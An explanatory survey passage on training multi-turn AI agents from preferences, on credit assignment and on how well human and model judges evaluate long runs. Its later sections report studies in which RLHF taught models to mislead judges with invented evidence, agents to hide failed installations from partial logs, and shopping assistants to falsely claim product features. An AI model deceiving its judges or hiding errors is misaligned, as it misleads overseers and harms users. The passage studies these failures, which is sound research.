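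The method stabilises DPO with two additions. First, the agent learns to imitate the expert before DPO begins, and some imitation continues alongside it. Without the initial imitation, a 2-billion-parameter model had 0% accuracy on the StableToolBench tool-use benchmark because none of its output was valid. Second, the method rewrites each decision in several formats, such as with renamed tools, so that the agent learns which action to take rather than how to write it.

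The results below are for a 9-billion-parameter model on τ-bench retail, where an agent serves simulated shoppers, and Mind2Web, which tests individual steps on websites.

| Method | τ-bench retail | Mind2Web | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 21.7% | 45.6% | 1× |
| Imitation with varied formats | 23.8% | 52.4% | not reported |
| DPO on whole runs (ETO) | 20.9% | 56.8% | not reported |
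| GRPO | 40.0% | not tested | 13.6× |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4% | 64.4% | 1.6× |

On τ-bench, the difference between Agentic-DPO and GRPO is within the margin of error, but Agentic-DPO's training steps took about an eighth of the time. Varying the formats accounts for little of the gain on τ-bench. It matters much more on StableToolBench, where it raised the 2-billion-parameter model from 57.1% to 83.4%, and the full method reached 90.9%. Comparing whole runs gave inconsistent results on τ-bench, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three training runs.

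No person judged these pairs. The method assumes that the expert's action is better than any other, so it penalises a sensible alternative as if it were a mistake. For example, if the expert searched for flights from Heathrow and the agent would have asked which London airport the traveller prefers, training makes the agent less likely to ask.

### Fixed pairs or fresh runs?

The strongest argument for learning from fixed preference pairs is that developers can collect them once, check them and reuse them. They don't need to run a half-trained agent on real accounts or build a simulator of, say, an airline. Human judgements of long runs are also too expensive to use for only one update.

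However, fixed pairs can't cover situations that only the new policy creates. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their method learns only in states that the expert visited. An agent that pays for the wrong hotel on turn 4 may spend the next 26 turns in situations that the recordings don't include. New runs include these situations, so the agent can learn to recover from its own mistakes, as LOOP's agent did when it stopped giving up after errors.

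Lanchantin and colleagues provide the best direct test of how much fresh responses matter. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with known answers and, separately, on chat requests scored by a reward model. They varied how often DPO used new responses from the model, and compared it with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The chat results are length-controlled win rates judged by GPT-4o.

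| Training method | New responses from | Maths (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| DPO | the starting model only | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO | the model as updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO | the latest model | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | the latest model | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Using fresh responses made far more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO, especially in chat. Updating the model that produced the responses once every ten steps gave almost the full benefit. DPO still needed tuning. Training sometimes diverged suddenly, and on maths the responses could become very short unless the team also updated the reference policy.

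Those results were for single replies, but the AppWorld experiments show a similar pattern for agents. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also trained an agent there with DMPO on pairs of fresh runs, and it succeeded on 59.0% of the normal tasks, about the same as with GRPO. LOOP scored higher, which shows that the algorithm still matters when the runs are fresh. The main evidence against needing fresh runs is Agentic-DPO, which matched GRPO without completing any during training. However, it used expert recordings of similar tasks, and its pairs weren't entirely fixed because it refreshed the agent's proposed mistakes.

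For an agent with a realistic simulator and a reliable score, LOOP's results favour fresh runs. Without those, expert recordings and same-state comparisons are an easier place to start. Occasionally refreshing the pairs with new runs is a compromise. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this would suit agents because training could continue while long runs finish, though they didn't test it. But new runs need new judgements. LOOP's six attempts at each of 72 tasks make 432 runs. Comparing them in pairs, with each run judged only once, would take a person 36 hours at ten minutes per comparison, as in WebGPT.

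## Why does one judgement on a long run teach so little?

Splitting LOOP's runs into pairs and picking one run from each pair would produce only 216 judgements. Each judgement carries at most one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. With up to 40 interactions per run, the agent could have made more than 17,000 decisions, and training would have at most 216 bits of information about which ones to repeat.

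Judging every turn separately would produce many more judgements, but they can still teach the wrong behaviour because a turn that looks poor by itself may lead to a better result.

### How much one answer can tell

A comparison carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If p is the chance that the person picks run A, the average information in the answer is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

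A pass/fail judgement carries 1 bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, and 0.47 bits when one outcome has a 90% chance. Mistakes by the judge reduce the useful information further.

Suppose one bad turn ruined a 30-turn booking. Identifying that turn takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, so a developer would need at least five comparisons even if each gave a full bit. A reviewer who points to the turn supplies all 4.9 bits at once. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that the steps of a run are visible, but only the final result gives evidence about whether a particular step was right.

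A pass-or-fail check has the same limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares it with pretraining, where a model can learn about 3 bits from each token of text, even late in training. A task that takes a million tokens and ends in a pass or fail provides at most one bit, or a millionth of a bit per token. Partial scores, such as LOOP's fraction of checks passed, raise this limit somewhat.

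The essay acknowledges that this is a limit on the information available, not a measure of what a model learns. Much of the information in pretraining data is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. A few bits can improve a model a lot if it already has most of the skills it needs and training only has to favour some of them. This is probably how LOOP's agent improved so much with only 72 training tasks.

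### Why longer runs need more judgements

Suppose a run has 50 steps, its score is the sum of what each step contributes, and luck adds independent noise with a variance of 1 at every step. A developer wants to know the effect of one choice, such as checking the cancellation terms before paying. The noise in the whole run's score has a variance of 50, so averaging n runs that include the choice gives:

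standard error = √(50 / n)

Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes 200 runs. If someone could score a single step alone, the variance would be 1 and 4 runs would be enough.

| Steps covered by one score | Variance of the noise | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 300 | 300 | 1,200 |

The table assumes that the developer already knows the average score without the choice. If the developer had to estimate that average too, with the same precision, every number in the last column would double.

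Comparisons are less efficient still, because they show which run was better but not by how much. Suppose a choice is worth one point, the noise is normally distributed and the judge always picks the run with the higher total. Over 50 steps, a run with that choice wins only 54% of the time against a run without it, and it takes about 630 comparisons for 54% to be two standard errors above 50%. If the judge could compare that step alone, the better choice would win 76% of the time and about 15 comparisons would be enough.

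One set of runs can provide estimates for all 50 steps, so the developer doesn't need 200 new runs for each one. But the calculation assumes that the same choice appears in 200 runs. A language model rarely writes the same message twice, so it has to generalise from similar ones.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that under GRPO a wrong tool call on turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. These errors average out over enough runs, but longer tasks need more runs. A perfect critic would remove the noise from the other 49 steps and bring the number of runs needed back down to 4, but an ordinary critic has to learn from the same final scores.

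Sometimes no number of runs is enough to show which action is better. Zhang proves this with an example, adapted here to hotel bookings. An agent sometimes phones the hotel and sometimes books online, its choice correlates with a fact missing from the log, and every run succeeds. The log is equally consistent with phoning being better or worse on average, because nobody saw what the other choice would have done in each run. Returning to exactly the same state and trying both choices would solve this.

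### The best next reply

A traveller asks for a flight to London on Thursday. The agent can send an itinerary at once or first ask when the traveller's meeting starts. A judge who sees only these two replies may prefer the itinerary, since it does what the traveller asked. But suppose a guessed itinerary suits the traveller 50% of the time, and asking first raises this to 90% but annoys the traveller enough to offset 10 percentage points of the gain. Asking first is then better, by 80 points to 50.

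Noise averages out over more judgements, but this error doesn't. If judges prefer the itinerary, collecting more of their comparisons makes the reward model more confident that the agent shouldn't ask. Developers who train each chat reply separately accept this risk. (A method called MONA makes training short-sighted on purpose, to prevent some kinds of reward hacking.)

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about clarifying questions. A rater can't easily tell whether asking is better than answering until they see the user's response and what the chatbot does with it. The paper's other example is a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake but is part of a strategy to raise the final price.

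In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much asking questions can help models write Python functions from descriptions that leave out important details. GPT-4o succeeded on 16.2% of tasks when it had to answer immediately and 40.4% when it could first question a simulated colleague. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 6.9% to 22.4%. The gains would be smaller for ordinary requests, because the team left out details deliberately, but an agent that had learned never to ask would have done very badly on these tasks.

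### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues solve this by comparing conversations only after they end. In their main experiment, a language model plays a teacher who must explain a topic to a student, also played by a language model. The student prefers to learn in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on activities, but the teacher doesn't know which at the start.

Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example conversations of about 10 to 15 turns, and the team trained small T5 language models on them to play both parts. Gemini then supplied the preferences, using a written description of good teaching. The team compared three ways of training the teacher:

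- Single-turn RLHF. Gemini compared two possible replies at the same point, with instructions to consider their effect on the rest of the conversation.
- Whole-conversation RLHF. A Bradley-Terry reward model scored the finished conversation, and a critic that made one prediction per turn helped to divide the credit.
- MTPO (multi-turn preference optimisation). This also used a critic, but replaced the reward model with a network that predicted which of two complete conversations Gemini would prefer. The teacher trained against its own conversations, with the aim of reaching a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time.

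The table gives the results for the better of two MTPO variants, with Gemini judging 1,000 conversations for each comparison.

| Comparison | Win rate, 770-million-parameter teacher | Win rate, 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against whole-conversation RLHF | 71% | 86% |

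The team also tried a less short-sighted version of single-turn training. For each pair of replies, they played out the rest of both conversations before asking for a preference. Whole-conversation RLHF still beat this version 59% of the time, as judged by a smaller model, nearly the same as its 60% against ordinary single-turn RLHF.

So letting the judge see the consequences wasn't enough. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels become outdated because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation. For example, a clarifying question helps little until the agent learns to use the answer well.

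Gemini supplied the training preferences and also judged the results, and no person compared any of these conversations. The experiment therefore measures how well each method fits Gemini's preferences. The models were also small, and the student was simulated.

In another test, the agent had to sell a car for as much as possible, which let the team compare preferences with a known reward. An agent trained on the sale price scored 58.4 and one trained on comparisons calculated from the prices scored 57.1, so using preferences instead of the price lowered the score only slightly in this task. With preferences collected in advance, MTPO scored 58.6 and whole-conversation RLHF scored 53.2.

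Comparing whole conversations removes the bias against clarifying questions, but the agent still gets one judgement for all its turns. The next three methods are meant to identify which turns deserve the credit.

### A critic that can see the answer

In Zhou and colleagues' programming task, the agent has up to ten rounds with the simulated colleague, who can see a correct version of the function. A run succeeds if the agent's function passes ten hidden tests. During training, the critic can also see the correct version. If that version has a special rule for refunds, the critic can recognise a question about refunds as useful without waiting for the test results.

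The critic learns from 15,000 recorded runs. Training pairs a run that earned more reward with one that earned less on the same task, and fits the critic's advantages with a Bradley-Terry formula:

P(run 1 does better) = σ(β × (sum of advantages in run 1 − sum of advantages in run 2))

This resembles the regret formula for human preferences, except that the tests determine which run is better. The agent then proposes 16 replies at each turn, and the critic ranks them. DPO trains the agent to prefer replies from the top half to those from the bottom half. The agent never sees the correct function.

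| Training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful runs | 28.2% |
| SWEET-RL, but the critic can't see the correct function | 31.2% |
| DPO on whole runs | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

When the critic wasn't given the correct function, scoring each turn worked less well than applying DPO to whole runs. The gain therefore depended on this extra information, not only on scoring turns separately. The method also needs plenty of data, and it did worse than DPO when both had only 3,000 training runs.

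The main obstacle for a booking agent would be finding something to show the critic, because a traveller's request rarely comes with a correct itinerary the way a programming exercise can come with a correct solution. The developer might instead show the critic information that arrives later, such as the traveller's complaints after the trip.

### Credit in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment asks whether an action is more common in successful runs than it is in general. For an agent in a given state, the answer is a ratio, which Bayes' rule lets us write in two ways:

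ratio = P(action | success) / P(action) = P(success | action) / P(success)

Suppose a booking agent checks the baggage rules in 20% of all runs that reach a certain point, but in 40% of those that go on to succeed. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a ratio of 2, so checking the rules doubles the chance of success and deserves extra credit. A ratio below 1 means the action makes success less likely.

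*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own language model to estimate this ratio. The method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and calculates the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. It divides each probability by the average for the run to estimate the ratio, then adds a correction based on that estimate to GRPO's advantage. This scoring uses only existing text and took about 8% of training time.

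Dividing by the run's average is a shortcut. The true ratio compares the probability of the same action with and without knowledge of the outcome, whereas HCAPO compares different actions in the same run. A click that the model would have made anyway can therefore get a high score even if it had no effect on success.

The method nevertheless worked well with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent succeeded on 73.8% of WebShop shopping tasks, compared with 66.1% for GRPO, and on 91.4% of ALFWorld household tasks, compared with 77.6%. It also learned to finish WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. But GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state, had already reached 72.8% and 90.8%, and the differences are well within the margins of error. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO results from earlier work.

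*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates P(success | action) without querying the model. If each action always leads to the same next state, this probability is the chance of success from that next state. The method estimates these chances by merging the states that several runs share, and rewards each step for the change in the logarithm of the chance. This improved success on ALFWorld by up to 24.6 points over GRPO and up to 4.7 points over the best competing step-level method. It depends on runs returning to identical states, which is common in a small simulated house and less likely in a long exchange with a customer.

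Agents can also name the steps that mattered. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents that summarise their work when it becomes too long and cite the turns that provided important evidence. The method gives cited turns more credit in successful runs, but removes the bonus if failed runs cite similar turns. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions. The test set had only 83 questions, so the lead was about seven questions. Smaller gains on two other sets of search tasks make luck a less likely explanation.

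### Hints at the faulty turn

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026), which describes a commercial coding agent, gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so training on that reward does little to correct it.

Cursor's remedy has three steps:

1. It writes a short hint for the faulty turn, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and inserts it into the text the model reads at that point.
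2. It calculates the model's token probabilities with the hint. The wrong tool becomes less likely and suitable tools become more likely.
3. It trains the model without the hint to match those probabilities, for that turn only. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole run continues alongside.

For example, if the model picks the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 2% of the time with it, training lowers the 30% towards 2%. The model gets a target probability for every possible token at the faulty turn, which is far more detailed than a pass or a fail. Cursor used the method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors.

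The hint teaches so much because someone or something has already found the fault and worked out how to fix it. This is feasible for a missing tool, which produces an error message. It is much harder for an early design decision that causes trouble 200 calls later. The hint also has to improve the model's behaviour, or the model will learn to copy a bad example.

### When outcome labels are enough in theory

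The arithmetic of noise might suggest that developers should always pay for step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, for learning from recorded runs, outcome labels are nearly as good in one important sense. They fit a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the known score of each run. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the error in predicting a new policy's average return is at most proportional to:

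√(H³ × C / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored runs, and C measures coverage, which is how much more often the new policy takes any action in any state than the recorded policy did. The extra data needed when only outcome labels are available grows as a power of H, not exponentially. The 50-fold increase in the earlier example is consistent with this result, so outcome labels can be "nearly as good" in theory and still require much more data in practice. Under this bound, doubling a run's length could require eight times as many runs.

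The proof has to deal with errors that cancel, because a learned reward can credit the wrong step and still get every total right, as with the robot's crouch and jump. But if different runs pass through the same state, the same ending will follow many different beginnings. Errors can cancel in all of these combinations only if the error up to that state is nearly the same in every run.

This is why coverage matters. Suppose an agent has two options on each of 30 turns, and the recorded agent picked at random. There are about a billion possible runs, so a policy that always follows one particular run produces it about a billion times as often as the recorded agent would. But if the state depends only on the turn number, the policy takes each action in that run only twice as often as the recorded agent would, so C is 2.

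Language models don't fit this favourable case well. If the state is the whole text so far, two runs that differ early on never reach the same state again, and C can grow to a billion in the same example. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO. Under the theorem, outcome labels are still comparable to step labels, but the number of runs it requires is impractical for both.

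The team extends the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as the range of possible scores grows. When one run is far better than the other, the answer is almost certain and gives little information about the size of the gap. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the range of scores stays small as runs get longer.

An agent that collects its own runs faces further difficulties. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that can learn efficiently from outcomes under suitable assumptions. But they also construct a two-step task where the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward if the agent sees only outcomes, but not if it sees a reward at each step. They further show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to guide exploration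 can fail, because the agent may never collect the runs that would correct the model.

Step labels have had a larger advantage in experiments than the theory predicts. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) tested reward models by having each pick the best of 500 solutions to a maths problem. Models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. Jia and colleagues argue that such gaps probably come from the training algorithms and not from a lack of information in the outcomes. One kind of outcome label checks only the final answer, so it also rewards solutions that reach that answer by faulty reasoning, which explains part of its gap.

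The theory also supports the use of advantages as step rewards, as in SWEET-RL. For any reference policy μ, the average return J of a new policy π satisfies:

J(π) − J(μ) = average over π's runs of [Σ advantage relative to μ]

The return of μ is fixed, so the policy that earns the most total advantage also earns the highest return. Jia and colleagues show that using Q-values instead of advantages can produce a worse policy. Q-values include the value of the state, so an agent can gain by staying in good states without making progress.

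### Ten turns or several hundred?

None of the four main methods relied on comparisons made by people, and three of them were tested on short runs.

| Work | Source of the judgement | Length of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shani and colleagues | Gemini's preferences between conversations; sale prices in the car task | about 10–15 turns in the teaching task |
| Zhou and colleagues (SWEET-RL) | hidden tests, or similarity to a reference web page | at most 10 rounds |
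| Tan and colleagues (HCAPO) | task success | about 6–8 steps on WebShop |
| Cursor (Composer 2.5) | a reward for the whole run, including test results, plus written hints | up to hundreds of tool calls |

According to Zhang, language-model agents now commonly take from 10 to more than 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one set-up for fixing software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If noise grows in proportion to length, an agent needs 30 times as many 300-turn runs as 10-turn runs to learn the effect of one choice equally well. Each longer run also takes more time to produce and judge.

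Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers and found that as tasks get longer, researchers are adding step-level signals to both training and evaluation. They warn that if both kinds of signal rest on the same idea of progress, an evaluation may miss the training signal's mistakes. Results on realistic long tasks would be a better test. Composer 2.5 comes closest to providing one, but Cursor's announcement doesn't separate the effect of its hints from the effects of harder tasks and more training.

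## Can people and reward models judge a long run correctly?

The estimates of how many judgements are needed for training assumed that the judge always picks the better run. Collecting enough comparisons averages out random errors, but not a mistake that the judge makes every time. Such mistakes are likely when a person has only a few minutes to review a long record, or sees only part of what the agent did.

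### People with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

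The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on rewards meant to resemble human judgement. For QuALITY, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. For APPS, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

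Then 35 people judged the QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They could consult the passage or run the program, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before → after RLHF | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
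| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at either task. The judges tried just as hard after RLHF, using all three minutes on QuALITY and slightly more time than before on the programs. But the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the judges wrote.

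### What the reward model was missing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a serious problem in this work's training code. The code cut each QuALITY passage to 482 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the policy could raise its score mainly by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

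They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version, but gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but shortened the passage again and withheld it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but the newer model and the reasoning were enough to stop the decline.

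Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the study with human judges. On APPS, they found that the study's code had truncated about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the APPS result. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, Wen's team says that popular training software commonly shortens inputs. They stand by their claim and say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real judges don't have time to check long documents.

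The critique removes most of the QuALITY evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people even when the reward model has the information it needs. The original result still matters for long runs, because the judge often won't have that information. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, five times as long as the judges had. The 30-turn booking with 1,000 tokens of flight listings per turn comes to 36,000 tokens, which would take nearly two hours to read.

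### When the judge sees only part of the run

Extra time doesn't help a judge who never sees the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem with an example in which an agent installs software and a person judges it from a log of the output. The agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can run the installation with a setting that discards error messages, but hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point, because the user would rather know.

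A hidden failure leaves a log that shows only the driver, just as if the agent had stopped after the driver. If the judge thinks these two explanations are equally likely, the log's value to the judge is −2, the average of 1 for stopping and 1 − 5 − 1 = −5 for a hidden failure. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, so hiding it makes the run look 2 points better while making it 1 point worse.

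If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are:

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A reward model fitted to this judge's comparisons learns the values in the right-hand column, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. Logging errors looks best to the judge only if the judge is more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure when the log has no CUDA message. In general, if hiding a failure lowers the score by r points, the judge's probability that the agent hid one must exceed 5 / (5 + r).

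Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The judge overestimates the trained policy's results more than those of the truly best policy, and considers the trained policy better.

They call the opposite failure overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that the judge won't underestimate its performance. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the judge is 90% sure that a missing CUDA message means a hidden failure. The best choice is to stop, which is worth 1 point but looks like −4.4 to the judge. Trying the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and the judge scores it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. In another of their examples, the agent prints a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work.

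So making judges more suspicious isn't a general solution. A judge who is 90% suspicious would make honest logging look best when the installation succeeds half the time, but would cause the wasted attempt when success is unlikely.

These two failures cover every case in which partial observation leads RLHF to a worse policy, under the paper's assumptions. The reason is simple arithmetic:

value to the judge = true value + overestimate − underestimate

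If a policy looks better to a judge than the best policy but is actually worse, the judge must, on average, overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove this for a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model and makes unlimited comparisons, when each state always produces the same observation. The result also applies to DPO, because DPO learns from the same comparisons.

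A developer who knew what the judge saw and believed could account for it when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated judge in four small test cases. The agent found the best policy in three but still hid errors in the fourth. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has turned error messages off, so the judge's comparisons can't determine separate rewards for the two. In practice, developers also don't know exactly what their judges believe. The tests used tables of a few states and no language models, so they illustrate the incentive but don't show how often real agents respond to it.

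Showing the judge every command would expose the trick in this example but also lengthen the record. A reward model can process a long record much faster than a person, which is a reason to consider using one instead.

### Reward models on whole runs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which tests how well models judge complete runs with tools. Each of its 1,171 pairs contains two runs that respond to the same request with the same tools available, and the judge has to pick the better one. The pairs cover planning (484), recovery from errors (361), requests for which no available tool helps (275) and requests that the agent should refuse (51). Most of the runs came from models working normally. In others, the researchers introduced mistakes, sometimes by keeping the tool calls and changing only what the agent told the user.

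The team tested 21 judges. Some were reward models that give each run a score, and others were language models that read both runs and choose between them. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | No useful tool | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (reads both runs) | 70% | 69% | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scores each run) | 69% | 65% | 70% | 67% | 59% |
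| GPT-5 (reads both runs) | 69% | 46% | 69% | 70% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-8B (reads both runs) | 51% | 36% | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of the 21 judges, at 69.96%, but it was barely better than guessing on refusals. GPT-5 was the best on refusals but did worse than guessing on the hard planning tasks. A developer who looks only at averages could easily choose the wrong judge.

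Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Language models that read both runs together declined most steeply, probably because reading both doubles the input. However, the longest single run has just under 30,000 tokens, so an input above 32,000 must combine two unusually long runs. The benchmark can't contain many such pairs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

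Accuracy follows a different pattern when runs are grouped by turns instead of tokens. Language-model judges averaged 60% on runs of up to five turns, 72% on runs of 16 to 20 turns and 66% on runs of more than 30. Models that score each run averaged 57%, 65% and 52% in the same groups. The amount of text the tools return may therefore affect a language-model judge's accuracy more than the number of decisions the agent made.

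Some of the errors were systematic:

- When no tool was needed, judges often preferred an agent that called one anyway to an agent that answered directly.
- After a tool error, judges gave credit for trying again even when the agent repeated exactly the same failed call.
- When the user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. In the booking example, this would mean favouring a well-executed Thursday booking after the traveller had asked for Friday.
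- Judges sometimes overlooked a harmful final action if the agent had been helpful for many turns beforehand.

An agent trained on such judgements could learn to pad its runs with pointless searches.

Language models produced the benchmark's labels. They judged each run three times against a written scoring guide, and the run's score was the median of the three. Further checks removed pairs whose order remained unclear. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on refusals. This shows that people can judge the pairs consistently, but not how often they agreed with the models' labels. Wang and colleagues chose pairs that were hard to tell apart, so a judge may do better on ordinary runs. The strongest models of late 2026 may also do better than those tested.

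A judge that is right 70% of the time can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt each task in a separate tool-use benchmark four times and had different judges select one attempt. The agent scored 48.7 on its first attempts and would have scored 61.5 if the best attempt had always been selected. With Qwen-Plus selecting, it scored 55.1, about half of the possible gain. With Llama-3.2-8B, it scored 49.4, almost the same as with random selection. Training demands more of a judge than selecting among four attempts does, because an agent in training adapts to the judge's mistakes.

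### Critiques and step-by-step judgements

A language model can save a judge time by pointing out possible errors. Li and colleagues' ToolRM writes such critiques for tool use, but they were tested with a model rather than with people. On 823 tasks, a small Qwen model wrote a tool call, received a critique and revised its answer. ToolRM's critiques raised accuracy by 11.4 points over using no critic. A critic without ToolRM's special training provided all but 2 of those points, so most of the benefit came from having a critique at all, though ToolRM used about a third as many tokens.

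The Qwen model received these critiques to correct itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person reading them would judge a run more accurately. Other researchers have tried to help human judges with critiques, automatically written tests and debates between models. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work hasn't been tested on subtle, misleading errors, with a 2022 study of critiques by Saunders and colleagues as an exception. A critic could also repeat the agent's false account of what happened, especially if it receives the same incomplete log as the judge.

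Judging one step at a time leaves fewer differences between the options. Training ToolRM on comparisons of single replies also made it better at judging responses to multi-turn tool tasks. The version that improved most went from 34% to 52%, while frontier models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 scored between 34% and 41%. A pair counted as correct only if the judge chose the better response in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Two reward models that score each response separately reached 60% and 61%, but order can't affect their scores, so guessing would give them 50%.

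These results measure how accurately the judge assesses tool use, but they don't show that an agent trained on its judgements would improve. The best evidence for having people mark individual steps comes from DeepMind's agents, which acted in a simulated house and did not use software tools. Clarifying questions also remain hard to judge step by step, because their value may become clear only several turns later.

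### Judging after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the judgement until the consequences are known, or at least simulated. Its experiments mainly used a shopping assistant that has a table of features and prices for three products, while the shopper knows only what they need, such as a television with 8K resolution. A shopper who rates the conversation straight away is partly rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, so the assistant can earn a better rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K.

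Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds two steps before the rating:

1. A simulated shopper talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates the result, such as discovering that the television lacks 8K.
3. The judge compares two conversations in the light of their results, and PPO or DPO trains the assistant on these preferences.

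The simulation can contain errors and still remove the incentive to exaggerate. If the developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, a false promise has no effect on whether the simulated television has 8K, and the assistant can improve the result only by helping the shopper make a better choice.

Liang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as both the judge and the simulator. They scored the actual value of a shopper's choice as −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Training with immediate feedback raised the assistant's ratings, but the actual value of the shoppers' choices fell below zero. Training with hindsight feedback raised both. The team then tested the two trained assistants on 200 people, each of whom used one.

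| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
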